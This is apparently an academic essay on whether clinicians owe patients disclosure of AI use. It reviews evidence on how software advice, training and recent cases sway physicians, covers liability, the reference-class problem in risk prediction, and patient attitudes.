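Hatherley also considers Ploug and Holm's argument, from their work on refusing machine diagnosis, that society regulates human bias more than software bias. They point to team decisions, consent rules, ethics teaching, malpractice suits and the threat to a doctor's reputation. Hatherley doubts that these safeguards work well on clinicians. He adds that most of them apply to software too, since a decision-support system always works alongside a person and its developer has a reputation to lose. For example, the company behind COMPAS, a program that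 predicts reoffending, faced several lawsuits over alleged racial bias.

But lawsuits and bad publicity follow only when somebody has noticed the bias. Some biases show up only in statistics on large numbers of patients, so neither the patient nor the clinician using the system will see them. Hatherley hopes that explanation tools will help clinicians catch biased outputs. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that tested this. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they used a sound model with explanations. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and these could mislead clinicians even with explanations.

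A clinician's bias is no easier for an individual patient to detect than a program's, and it is harder for a hospital to measure. A hospital can change the sex or ethnicity in a record, run the program again and compare the outputs, as Ploug and Holm suggest in their article on contesting diagnoses. They also argue that a patient who suspects bias should be able to find out what data the developers used, how it was categorised and how the system was tested.

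The same article finds no relevant difference between machines and professionals that would justify a double standard, and it calls for requirements on clinicians as well. It argues that these would have to differ from the requirements on machines, because asking for a clinician's "training data" makes no sense. But the request makes some sense, because a surgeon who trained in a department that operated on nearly every patient also learned from an unusual sample.

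A warning about a measured disparity is more useful to a patient than a general warning that software or doctors may be biased. If an audit finds that the prostate program underestimates the risk of spread in black men, a black patient whose physician still uses it needs to hear that his true risk is probably higher than 15 per cent, because the corrected figure could exceed his own threshold. He would need the same warning about a pathologist with the same record of error. Hospitals can audit programs more easily than pathologists, so physicians will probably owe patients this warning about software more often.

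## How strongly machine advice, training and recent cases sway clinicians

A skewed prediction or a badly chosen threshold affects a patient's decision only if it changes what his physician recommends. People who see machine advice as no greater a threat to autonomy than training or experience assume that it sways physicians no more than their training and recent patients do. Researchers have measured all of these influences, but they have mostly studied training and recent cases in medical records and machine advice in experiments, so the figures are not directly comparable.

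### Recent patients

A pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lung, often causes shortness of breath, which also has many less serious causes. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, used records from US Veterans Affairs hospitals to examine whether emergency physicians test for embolism more readily just after diagnosing one. On average, they tested 9 per cent of patients who arrived short of breath. In the ten days after a physician diagnosed an embolism, her testing rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of about 15 per cent. Ly found no significant difference in testing over the next fifty days.

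Ly compared each physician's behaviour before and after the diagnosis, so differences between cautious and relaxed doctors do not alone explain the result. The later patients did not appear to be at higher risk. Physicians did not test more for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, or order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. Fear of being sued is also an unlikely explanation, since patients cannot sue these physicians for malpractice in civil court. Ly could not tell whether the extra tests were wasteful or whether the physicians had previously tested too little.

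The health economist Manasvini Singh looked for a similar effect in delivery rooms. According to UMass Amherst, she found that after a complicated vaginal delivery, physicians were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean. After a complicated caesarean, they were 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to deliver the next one vaginally. The ranges come from different statistical models, and the smallest estimates are close to zero.

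Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on Singh's study, report that only the immediately preceding delivery mattered and that the effect disappeared when the deliveries were more than 72 hours apart. Switching after a failure is a reasonable way to learn if successive cases are alike, but consecutive patients in a delivery room usually aren't. Outcomes for mothers and babies were slightly worse when physicians switched, and more experienced physicians switched more often.

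Some experiences affect doctors for longer. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied doctors in Ontario who had a patient admitted to hospital with a major bleed while taking the drug. In the 90 days after the bleed, the odds that these doctors prescribed warfarin to similar patients were 21 per cent lower than in the 90 days before. For a doctor who had prescribed it to half of such patients, that would mean a fall to about 44 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to none. But the reduction was larger among patients treated later after the bleed, so the effect does not seem to have faded as it did in Ly's study.

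Doctors did not prescribe more warfarin after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke. They apparently reacted to harm from a drug they had prescribed but not to harm that the drug might have prevented. A patient who fears a stroke much more than a bleed would want his doctor to give more weight to the risk of stroke.

### Residency and the place of work

Habits from residency can last for years. Candice Chen and colleagues studied doctors who completed residency between 1992 and 2010, according to George Washington University's *Doctors Trained in Higher Expenditure Regions Continue to Spend More* (2014). The American Medical Association's *Residency location affects physicians' spending patterns* gives the sample as 2,851 primary care physicians and 491,948 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Immediately after residency, physicians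 who had trained in high-spending regions spent 29 per cent more than those trained in low-spending ones. The gap persisted for up to 15 years, even among physicians who moved to lower-spending regions.

The gap averaged $1,847 per patient across all the physicians. It fell to $522 when the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, physicians and communities, so most of the raw gap had causes other than training. Training may not explain all of the remaining $522 either, because doctors who favour intensive medicine may choose to train where it is common.

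Physicians also keep changing after residency. Weng, Van Parys and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists*, followed 2,714 internists who moved to a new region when they finished training. Ten years later, those who had moved to regions with heavier use of medical services had become less able to practise conservatively when appropriate.

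The physicians in these studies were not asked whether they were aware of the influences, which would have been hard to notice. A rise of 1.4 percentage points means one extra embolism test for roughly every seventy patients, and the physicians in Ly's study saw an average of only 56.5 patients with shortness of breath over the whole period. A physician might well remember last week's embolism, but she could not work out from her own practice how much it had changed her testing, and her next patient would have no way of knowing about that earlier case.

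### Correct and incorrect advice from software

Researchers who test machine advice usually show clinicians written cases or images and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. In the University of Michigan's experiment with biased models, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73 per cent of the time without help. A sound model with no explanations raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points.

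Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a twenty-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The errors lowered scores despite the course, though the trial could not measure whether the course reduced the effect, because every physician had taken it.

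Experience gives some protection against bad machine advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. In Singh's study, by contrast, the previous delivery had more influence on more experienced clinicians.

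These experiments show that clinicians follow bad advice from software, but they would follow some bad advice from colleagues too. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared the two directly in *Do as AI say*. They gave 265 physicians chest X-rays with written advice, some of it wrong. People had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled it as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. The radiologists among the participants rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it had.

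The experiment is good evidence that a machine's advice sways clinicians about as much as a colleague's. It is less informative about the influence of lectures and recent patients, which it did not include. Physicians' trust in AI may also have changed since 2021.

### Comparing the size of the effects

| Influence | Method | Sample | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent embolism diagnosis | Hospital records | 7,370 physicians, 416,720 visits | Testing up 1.4 points for ten days | Ly |
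| Complications in the previous delivery | Records from two hospitals over 21 years | 231 physicians, 86,345 deliveries | Switching up 0.1 to 2.4 points | Singh, as described by UMass Amherst |
| A patient's bleed on warfarin | Matched patients, before and after | 530 physicians | Odds of prescribing down 21 per cent | Choudhry and colleagues |
| Residency in a high-spending region | Medicare claims | 2,851 physicians, 491,948 patients | Spending up $522 per patient after adjustment | Chen and colleagues, as described by George Washington University |
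| Biased diagnostic model | Randomised experiment with written cases | 457 clinicians | Accuracy down 11.3 points | University of Michigan |
| Wrong suggestions on mammograms | Reading experiment | 27 radiologists | Accuracy of 20 to 46 per cent, against about 80 per cent with correct suggestions | Dratsch and colleagues |
| Language-model errors in half the cases | Randomised trial with written cases | 44 physicians | Accuracy down 14 points | Qazi and colleagues |

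Machine advice had several times the effect of a recent patient in these studies, but the experimenters made the software wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, while the human studies measured small shifts across ordinary practice. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, errors in half the cases lowered overall accuracy by 14 points. If the correct recommendations had the same effect in both groups, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. A system that was wrong in one case out of twenty would then lower overall accuracy by 1.4 points compared with a system that was never wrong. The figure in Ly's study is the same, but it measures tests ordered rather than correct diagnoses.

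The calculation includes only the harm from bad advice. A physician who changes her mind because of good advice has also been swayed, and software can offer advice about every patient she sees. Specific advice about a case probably sways a physician more than the memory of her last patient. That is also true of a colleague's advice, so the size of the effect does not by itself distinguish software from people.

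A few words in a patient's record can also sway physicians. UCLA Health describes a study, led by Ly, of 108,000 patients with heart failure who went to emergency departments short of breath. Some records mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit, while others gave a broader reason. Ly concluded that physicians can fix on the first explanation they read, which may delay testing for an embolism. Such a note resembles a machine's output more than a lecture does, because it is about this patient and may reach the physician before she has formed her own view.

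### Too much trust and too little

The experiments with wrong advice are evidence of automation bias. Clinicians can also show the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. Hatherley cites research in which this tendency was most common among people with relevant expertise. He thinks it plausible that clinicians are more likely to act on their own biased judgements than on a system's biased outputs.

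In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) may have found an example of aversion. They randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a set of difficult cases, and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had access may have distrusted the model's answers, or they may have used it only to look things up. Doctors have had much more practice with such tools since then.

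The same person can have both tendencies. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study thought less of advice they believed came from AI, but wrong advice still misled physicians when it was labelled as AI. A low opinion of software in general is therefore weak evidence that a clinician will resist a particular output, and Hatherley's comparison needs more support than the research on aversion provides.

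Aversion to algorithms also supports the view that machine advice and a clinician's training or experience pose comparable threats to autonomy. If a physician ignores an accurate prediction because she dislikes computers, her patient gets worse advice for a reason he cannot see. Keeping software out of the consultation would not correct the physician's own errors.

It can also be hard to tell automation bias from sensible reliance. A physician who relies on a system that is right nineteen times out of twenty will sometimes accept its wrong advice. If she is less reliable than the system, she could make more mistakes by overruling it whenever she disagreed. Her reliance is biased when she follows the system despite having information that should make her doubt it, and an experiment can detect this only if the case included that information.

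### Why some advice is costly to ignore

An input's influence is how much it changes the physician's decision. It has authority if she has a reason to follow it whatever she thinks of its merits, or if she must justify not following it. A memory of last week's patient may influence her strongly, but it has no authority, since nobody will ask her why she ignored it.

Pozzi and colleagues use a related definition from the philosopher Arnon Keren, under which an authority gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. They argue that a system's output should not usually have this status, because clinicians need to weigh it against everything else they know about the patient. They think the clinician's opinion should not have it either, because treating that opinion as final would lose whatever the system could add.

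Hospitals give software authority when they buy it and make its recommendation the default. Public figures can add to this authority. A day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected to portrayals of AI as smarter than physicians, which they thought diminished physicians' expertise (Littrell, 2026, *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*).

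Others can also examine a stored output later, which they cannot do with a lecture the clinician half remembers. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists questions that might come up in a lawsuit, including whether the clinician considered the AI's input, whether and why she overrode it, and whether she documented her reasoning.

The research behind Bettelheim's report on doctors who disagree with AI suggests that these questions could matter to juries. In the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the bleed case, just over 56 per cent sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, half when the software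 had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent when the software had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7 per cent did so when the software had found the cancer.

When the radiologist and the software had both missed the bleed, half of participants sided with the patient against the radiologist, compared with a third of those who were also told how often the software's negative results were wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right.

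Participants judged only radiologists who had been wrong and whose patients had suffered serious harm. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm is unlikely to be sued, so the results exaggerate how often disagreement leads to legal trouble. The verdicts were also hypothetical, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. But physicians who worry about lawsuits will be thinking of the cases that go badly.

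A physician who is unsure whether an AI system is right may have a legal reason to follow its advice. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors considered a physician choosing a dose of a chemotherapy drug. The researchers concluded that the threat of liability for following AI advice was smaller than one might expect, though real juries may react differently.

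Having radiologists read a scan before they see the software's result reduces the pressure. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the software had correctly flagged. The radiologist had read the scan either once, after seeing the software's result, or twice, before and after seeing it. Penn State reports that nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one reading, and 53 per cent after two. The first of the two readings also gives the patient a judgement that the software has not yet influenced, but many radiologists do not have time for it.

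Physicians can bear this responsibility even if they did not choose the software. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death that involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable, because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. The American Medical Association wants new laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and to hold hospitals and insurers responsible for harmful errors from products they require.

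Clinical guidelines and specialists' written opinions have the same kind of authority as software, since a physician who departs from them may also have to explain herself in court. Lectures, recent cases and the other familiar influences that support the parity argument mostly lack this authority. If software threatens autonomy more than they do, the reason is more likely its authority than its ability to change physicians' minds.

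### When a physician should defer

Following a system can be right if it is correct more often than the physician. Pozzi and colleagues argue that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, but this objection has become harder to sustain for diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* compared its system MAI-DxO with a group of generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

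If the system's and a physician's errors were independent, the system would be right in about nine in ten of the hard cases where they disagreed and one of them was right. The system alone would be right in 0.83 × 0.64, or 53 per cent, of all the hard cases, and the physician alone in 0.17 × 0.36, or 6 per cent. If they tended to err on the same cases, the system's advantage would be even greater.

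This reasoning assumes that the physician knows nothing relevant that the system does not. That assumption can fail, as in Pozzi and colleagues' example of the 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. His doctor, Dr Parker, can see that he is stable, and she hears that he is worried about blood thinners because of an earlier bad experience. The hypothetical system may be working mainly from the scan. Its record on patients for whom it had all the important information is little evidence of how well it will do when some is missing.

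The other difficulty is that the system and Dr Parker agree about the diagnosis but not about what to do. Durán and Jongsma raised the same difficulty with their sepsis example. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both recommendations are cautious. Full treatment guards against another clot and monitoring guards against a bleed, so diagnostic accuracy cannot settle the choice.

It is therefore most reasonable for a physician to defer to the system on a diagnosis or prediction, when developers have tested it on similar patients and she has no important information that it lacks. Even then, she has to decide with the patient what to do about the result.

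The physician can sometimes find an option between obeying the system and ignoring it. Dr Parker might reconsider and suggest a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had first proposed. She could also repeat a test or look for more evidence. Pozzi and colleagues think that disagreement can improve care by showing the physician that she should be less certain. They object to a rule that always requires a second doctor, partly because a patient with a clot may need treatment quickly and partly because the second doctor might just add a third opinion.

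A clinician's agreement with the system also deserves some suspicion, because both may be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and co-authors. It makes the clinician more confident and gives her less reason to look again. In Bernstein's study, participants were also somewhat more lenient towards a radiologist who missed the bleed if the software had missed it too, so a physician may feel safest, legally as well as medically, when she makes the same mistake as the system.

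### From a swayed physician to a patient's choice

When software changes a physician's recommendation, her patient may still hear about every reasonable option and reject her advice. The influence threatens his autonomy only if something else happens in the consultation, for example if she leaves out an option, misleads him about the risks, or presses him to agree.

Suppose a doctor whose patient recently bled on warfarin now sees a man with atrial fibrillation. He can still choose to take the drug if she tells him how much it would reduce his risk of stroke, how likely it is to cause bleeding, and that she leans against it. But if she never mentions it because of the earlier bleed, she has made the decision for him. In their research on warfarin, Choudhry and colleagues counted prescriptions, so they could not tell how many patients had heard about the drug and declined it.

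In an emergency, a clinician's influence over a patient can easily become control. A woman in labour usually has to rely on her obstetrician's account of whether a caesarean is urgent, and has no time to get another opinion. If a previous patient's complications lead the obstetrician to exaggerate the danger, the woman may agree to the operation without a real opportunity to choose.

A less familiar risk is that the authority of software may discourage physicians from mentioning alternatives to its recommendation. If a physician mentions an alternative and the patient chooses it, she may have to record why she departed from the system and defend the decision if things go wrong. She could avoid this by not mentioning the alternative. None of these studies tested whether physicians do this, but Bernstein worries that the same legal incentive leads to defensive medicine, in which clinicians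 order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

Suppose the software flags a shadow on a man's lung scan, but his radiologist is confident it is harmless. She recommends another scan anyway because she is afraid of being sued, and tells him only that it would be sensible to check. He will take this as her medical opinion, when she actually thinks he doesn't need the scan. He could make his own decision if she told him that the software had flagged something, that she thinks it is a false alarm, and that a second scan would settle the matter but would mean some radiation and a few anxious weeks.

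## Predictions about the individual patient

Software that flags a shadow on a man's lung has produced a finding about him, whereas his radiologist's training taught her about lungs in general. This is the remaining difference that might justify a special rule for software. In steps, the argument is:

1. Training and experience are about patients in general, but a machine-learning output comes from this patient's data and bears on this patient's decision.
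2. Clinicians normally tell patients about information of that kind, such as test results and specialists' opinions.
3. Therefore, clinicians should tell patients about machine-learning outputs.

Step 1 is true of lectures, but clinicians also form views about individual patients. For example, a surgeon may see that a man is breathless after walking from the waiting room and predict that he would cope badly with a long anaesthetic. Her prediction uses data about him, and she learned to make it from earlier patients, as the program did. Her residency corresponds to the program's training data, and her impression of this man corresponds to its output. The argument is a good objection to comparing an output with a lecture, but it gives no reason to treat the output differently from her own judgement about him.

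Step 2 combines two practices that lead to different disclosures. Patients hear their blood test results but, as Pruski noted, not how the laboratory analysed the sample. When a doctor consults a cardiologist, she usually tells the patient, who can then ask to see the cardiologist. The patient should hear the prediction if an output is like a test result, and also where it came from if it is like a specialist's opinion.

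The comparison with a test result has another weakness. Two laboratories that measure the potassium in one blood sample should get nearly the same answer, because the sample contains a definite amount of potassium. But two good programs can estimate very different risks for the same patient without either being faulty.

### Which other patients count as similar

*Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* explains that a patient's risk of 11 per cent means that about 11 of every 100 people with the same risk factors will develop the disease. The figure therefore depends on which risk factors the developers chose.

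Suppose 100 of 1,000 past patients had a heart attack within ten years. One model matches a new patient with the 200 of them who share his age and blood pressure. Another also uses kidney function and matches him with only 50.

| Facts the model uses | Similar patients | Heart attacks among them | His predicted risk | Rate among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and blood pressure | 200 | 30 | 15% | 70 of 800, or 8.8% |
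| Age, blood pressure and kidney function | 50 | 3 | 6% | 97 of 950, or 10.2% |

Both models are accurate on average, since the predictions in each row add up to the 100 heart attacks that occurred. But if the man's doctor prescribes a statin whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10 per cent, the man gets the drug only under the simpler model.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to the logician John Venn, who observed in 1866 that any individual belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Each class can have its own rate of heart attacks. Stern quotes the mathematician Richard von Mises, who thought it "total nonsense" to call any one of these rates the individual's risk. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) agree in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*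 that truly individual risks do not exist.

The model with kidney function is often better because it uses more information. If the 50 people all belong to the larger group of 200, the other 150 had 27 heart attacks, a rate of 18 per cent, and the simpler model overstated the man's risk by grouping him with them. But one more fact could reverse the result. If 20 of the 50 had a family history of heart disease, as he does, and all three heart attacks occurred among those 20, his estimated risk is 15 per cent again.

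Narrower groups also contain fewer people, which makes their rates less certain. With 3 heart attacks among 50 people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16 per cent, which includes the doctor's threshold. She may have good reason to use the 6 per cent figure, but she has not discovered the man's true risk.

A surgeon who says "men like you do well" is also judging the patient by a group, and she probably can't say who is in it. Her remark at least sounds like an opinion, while a patient may mistake a model's "15 per cent" for a measurement of his own body.

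### How much comparable models disagree

Gaps as large as the one between 15 and 6 per cent occur in practice. Stern reports a comparison by Lemeshow and co-authors of two models that predicted deaths in intensive care about equally well. Across 11,320 patients, the average difference between the predictions was only one percentage point, because differences in opposite directions largely cancelled out. But for 19.8 per cent of patients, the two predictions were more than 20 points apart. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, with only three in common.

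Models that use the same facts can also give different predictions for the same patient. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate, from the same six facts about a patient, whether an ovarian tumour was cancerous. They varied the statistical method, the way of measuring tumours and handling missing data, the hospital that supplied the patients, and the random sample used for training. They then applied every model to the same 100 patients.

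When only the random sample varied, and each sample contained 10,000 patients, the middle 95 per cent of estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When every factor in the experiment varied, they spanned 39 points. This wider range was 46 points with samples of 400 patients, so more data did little to reduce it. Some of the models had no clinical value, so the range exaggerates the disagreement among models that a hospital would consider using. But the experiment left out the kind of disagreement that arises when one model uses kidney function and another does not.

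*Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 techniques for predicting cardiovascular disease, using the records of 3.6 million patients in England. For patients with a risk of about 10 per cent according to QRISK3, a calculator that British general practitioners use, one machine-learning model predicted a risk of 2.9 to 9.2 per cent. Part of this gap arose because some models wrongly treated patients whose records ended early as if they had stayed healthy, and so underestimated the risk.

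Disagreement about probabilities matters less when it leaves the decision unchanged. In the ovarian experiment, estimates varied widely, but an average of 11 per cent of models gave estimates on the opposite side of a 10 per cent threshold from the majority. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* similarly reports that models with very different probabilities usually classified more than 70 per cent of patients the same way.

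That still leaves many patients whose treatment could depend on which model the hospital bought. Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho (2026), in *Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk*, trained five models on records of Brazilian patients with covid-19. The models' overall performance was almost identical. In 66.5 per cent of test cases, all five correctly predicted whether the patient would die, and in 11.5 per cent all five were wrong. In the remaining 22 per cent, the models disagreed.

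Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, point out that most models give a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty. A physician therefore cannot tell her patient whether another reasonable model would have changed her advice. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that companies selling high-risk systems search for equally accurate models and let the organisations that use the systems see where the predictions conflict. This would help most when a patient's risk is near the decision threshold. If a model puts a man's risk at 12 per cent, he has good reason to hear that other models might put it at 8, though he probably wouldn't if the estimate were 70 per cent.

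### Whether a closer fit helps the patient

An uncertain prediction can still be better than the habit it replaces. A group of 50 similar people is a closer match for the man than "everyone with a tumour", the group a surgeon in effect uses if she learned to operate on nearly all her patients. Barreñada and colleagues accept that a model can improve outcomes across a population even though its estimates for individuals are unreliable.

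Cohen suggests that differences in patients' medical interests may favour machine learning, because one of its main aims is care that is "more particularized in its chance of success for this patient". He also doubts that telling patients about the software would help them protect those interests, since they probably couldn't judge whether it improved their care. Non-medical interests are harder for a program to capture, and Cohen thinks doctor and patient should discuss them when they decide together.

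If Cohen is right about the fit, individual prediction makes a patient's choice better informed, provided he is told the prediction. Cohen also imagines patients and doctors changing the facts in a program to see how its advice changes. His example is the care of very premature babies, for whom an existing calculator estimates survival from three characteristics, including the baby's sex and whether the mother received steroids. The man with two predicted risks would learn more from seeing 15 per cent fall to 6 when his doctor entered his kidney function than from being told only that a computer was involved. But Cohen worries that people may trust a program more just because they have adjusted it.

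### Inferences about a patient's private life

A prediction can serve a patient's medical interests and still offend him. Cohen describes research that used health records to predict which men were at high risk of contracting HIV, so that physicians could consider offering them pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs that prevent infection. He asks whether a physician who recommends PrEP partly because of such a prediction needs to tell the patient about it.

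Suppose a man comes in about a sore knee, and his physician suggests PrEP because a program has flagged his record. He may object that someone has drawn a conclusion about his sex life from facts he gave for other purposes, even though he can refuse the drug and the suggestion may protect him from HIV. In *There hasn't been a push to identify patients in the emergency department*, a set of interviews with hospital staff, one physician suggested that recent tests for gonorrhoea or chlamydia could trigger a flag.

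The suggestion can also carry a stigma. Schroeder, Hennessy and colleagues (2024), in *PrEP-associated stigma in Europe*, surveyed 221 people who used PrEP and 157 who did not. Twenty-eight per cent of users kept their use secret or would do so, and 46 per cent of non-users would keep it secret if they took PrEP. Some of the researchers worked for the drug company ViiV Healthcare.

The man could object just as strongly if his physician had guessed the same thing from his manner or clothes. The program differs mainly in that it can check every record, including those of men whose physicians would never have considered the question. This lets more men hear about a useful drug, but it also increases the number who face an unwelcome inference.

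In this case, knowing the source of the suggestion helps the patient, because he knows far more about his sex life than his record contains. Two physicians in the emergency department interviews feared that an algorithm would miss people whose risk was not obvious from their charts. It could also flag someone whose chart is misleading. If the physician explains what prompted her, the man can tell her that the tests were routine or that his circumstances have changed. If he asks why she raised the subject, she can't honestly say that she asks everyone unless that is true.

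### The prediction and its source

A prediction has content, such as "your risk is 15 per cent", and a source, such as the program that calculated it. A patient usually needs the content to choose a treatment, because he cannot weigh a risk he has never heard of. He cannot learn how large the risk is from the source alone.

A patient can better judge a risk figure if he knows which patients it comes from and what it leaves out. A doctor might say that 30 of 200 people with his age and blood pressure had heart attacks, but that the figure doesn't account for his kidneys. He then knows how far to rely on it, even if she doesn't mention software. If she doesn't know the basis for the figure, she should say that she is simply trusting a program. She should also explain the basis for her own estimates, because "I expect you to do well" means something different from a surgeon who has treated four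 such patients than from one who has treated four hundred.

### Predicting death

Petersson, Vincent and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department*, interviewed 18 staff at two Swedish emergency departments about a program they had not yet used, which predicts unexpected death within 30 days of a visit. Suppose a doctor is about to send a man home when the program predicts that he has a high risk of dying. If she still thinks he should go, he needs to know about the risk, since he might prefer to stay or to have someone with him. The risk matters much more to that choice than whether a program or an experienced nurse identified it.

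The case is harder when the patient is dying. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* reports a randomised trial with 20,506 cancer patients. Researchers sent oncology clinicians mortality predictions and prompts to talk with high-risk patients about their understanding of the illness and their priorities. These conversations rose from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent of encounters with high-risk patients. Use of cancer drugs such as chemotherapy at the end of life fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent.

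The percentages don't show whether treatment fell because patients thought about their priorities and chose less of it, which would be good for autonomy, or because clinicians stopped offering it after a prediction they did not share with patients, which would be bad for autonomy.

Some patients do not want to know their prognosis. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, the residents thought that patients should decide whether to hear how long they had left to live. *The Right to Know* sets out the dispute behind this view. Roberto Andorno argues that unwanted disclosure violates patients' autonomy by taking away their choice about whether to know. Joel Anderson and Warren Lux hold that autonomous action requires an accurate understanding of oneself, which suggests that ignorance can also reduce autonomy.

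Davies and Savulescu argue in *The Right Not to Know* (2020) that patients have no unlimited right to ignorance, even if autonomy means doing what one wants, and that they may sometimes refuse to know, even if autonomy means a duty to govern oneself. This seems right for a woman with advanced cancer who asks not to hear any figures. Her doctor can respect that and still ask what she would want if she became too ill to leave home. But if she wants a treatment that takes six months to work, and she will probably die sooner, she cannot understand the choice unless her doctor tells her at least that the treatment is unlikely to help her in time.

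Fear of distressing patients is a reason to give them a prognosis carefully, but the evidence gives limited support for withholding it. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care*, a systematic review, describes one study in which patients' working relationship with their doctors was stronger three months after a discussion of incurability and survival. Another study found no significant association between discussing life expectancy and that relationship. Patients who agree to such discussions may differ from those who refuse, so these results are weak evidence about a patient who has said she does not want to know.

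It is also hard to ask a patient whether she wants to know without giving the answer away. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* cites Karagianis's objection that a person must understand that she is at risk before she can consent to not knowing more. If an oncologist asks only the patients the program has flagged, the question reveals the prediction. *From bedside to bench* recommends finding out early whether, when and how patients want to hear about their risk. A clinic could ask everyone with advanced cancer at the first visit, before anyone runs the program, and ask them all again as the illness progresses. An oncologist who relies on her own sense of who is dying would need to do the same.

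## What patients care about, and whether that settles what is material

Researchers have asked patients and the wider public whether they want to know when a doctor has used software, and how they react when they find out. If enough people care, the use of software might be material, and a doctor would then have to tell patients about it, even though she doesn't tell them about the lectures and journals that inform her advice.

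Jessica Findley and co-authors (2020) argue that information is likely to be material if disclosing it leads a substantial number of patients to change their consent decisions. They expect a doctor's use of machine learning to meet this test, because media coverage of AI is full of hype and fear, and because people often avoid algorithms that outperform human judgement. Hatherley sets out their argument in order to reject it.

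A patient may want to know about software, or trust his doctor less after hearing about it, and still go ahead with the operation. Only a changed decision meets Findley's test directly. The test in *Canterbury* is easier to meet, because a reasonable person can attach significance to a fact that doesn't change his decision.

### Wanting to know

Cohen asks readers how they would feel if they discovered that a system had helped to shape their care and nobody had told them, and whether they know if their physician used one at their last visit. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 46 per cent were unsure whether a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37 per cent thought that none had, and 16 per cent said that one had. Of those who said that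 one had, only 22 per cent felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

Seventy-two per cent of respondents considered it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI, and 63 per cent wanted more say over whether providers used it. Eighty-one per cent thought a provider should tell them about AI used to make a diagnosis, compared with 64 per cent for ordering prescription refills and 56 per cent for scheduling an appointment.

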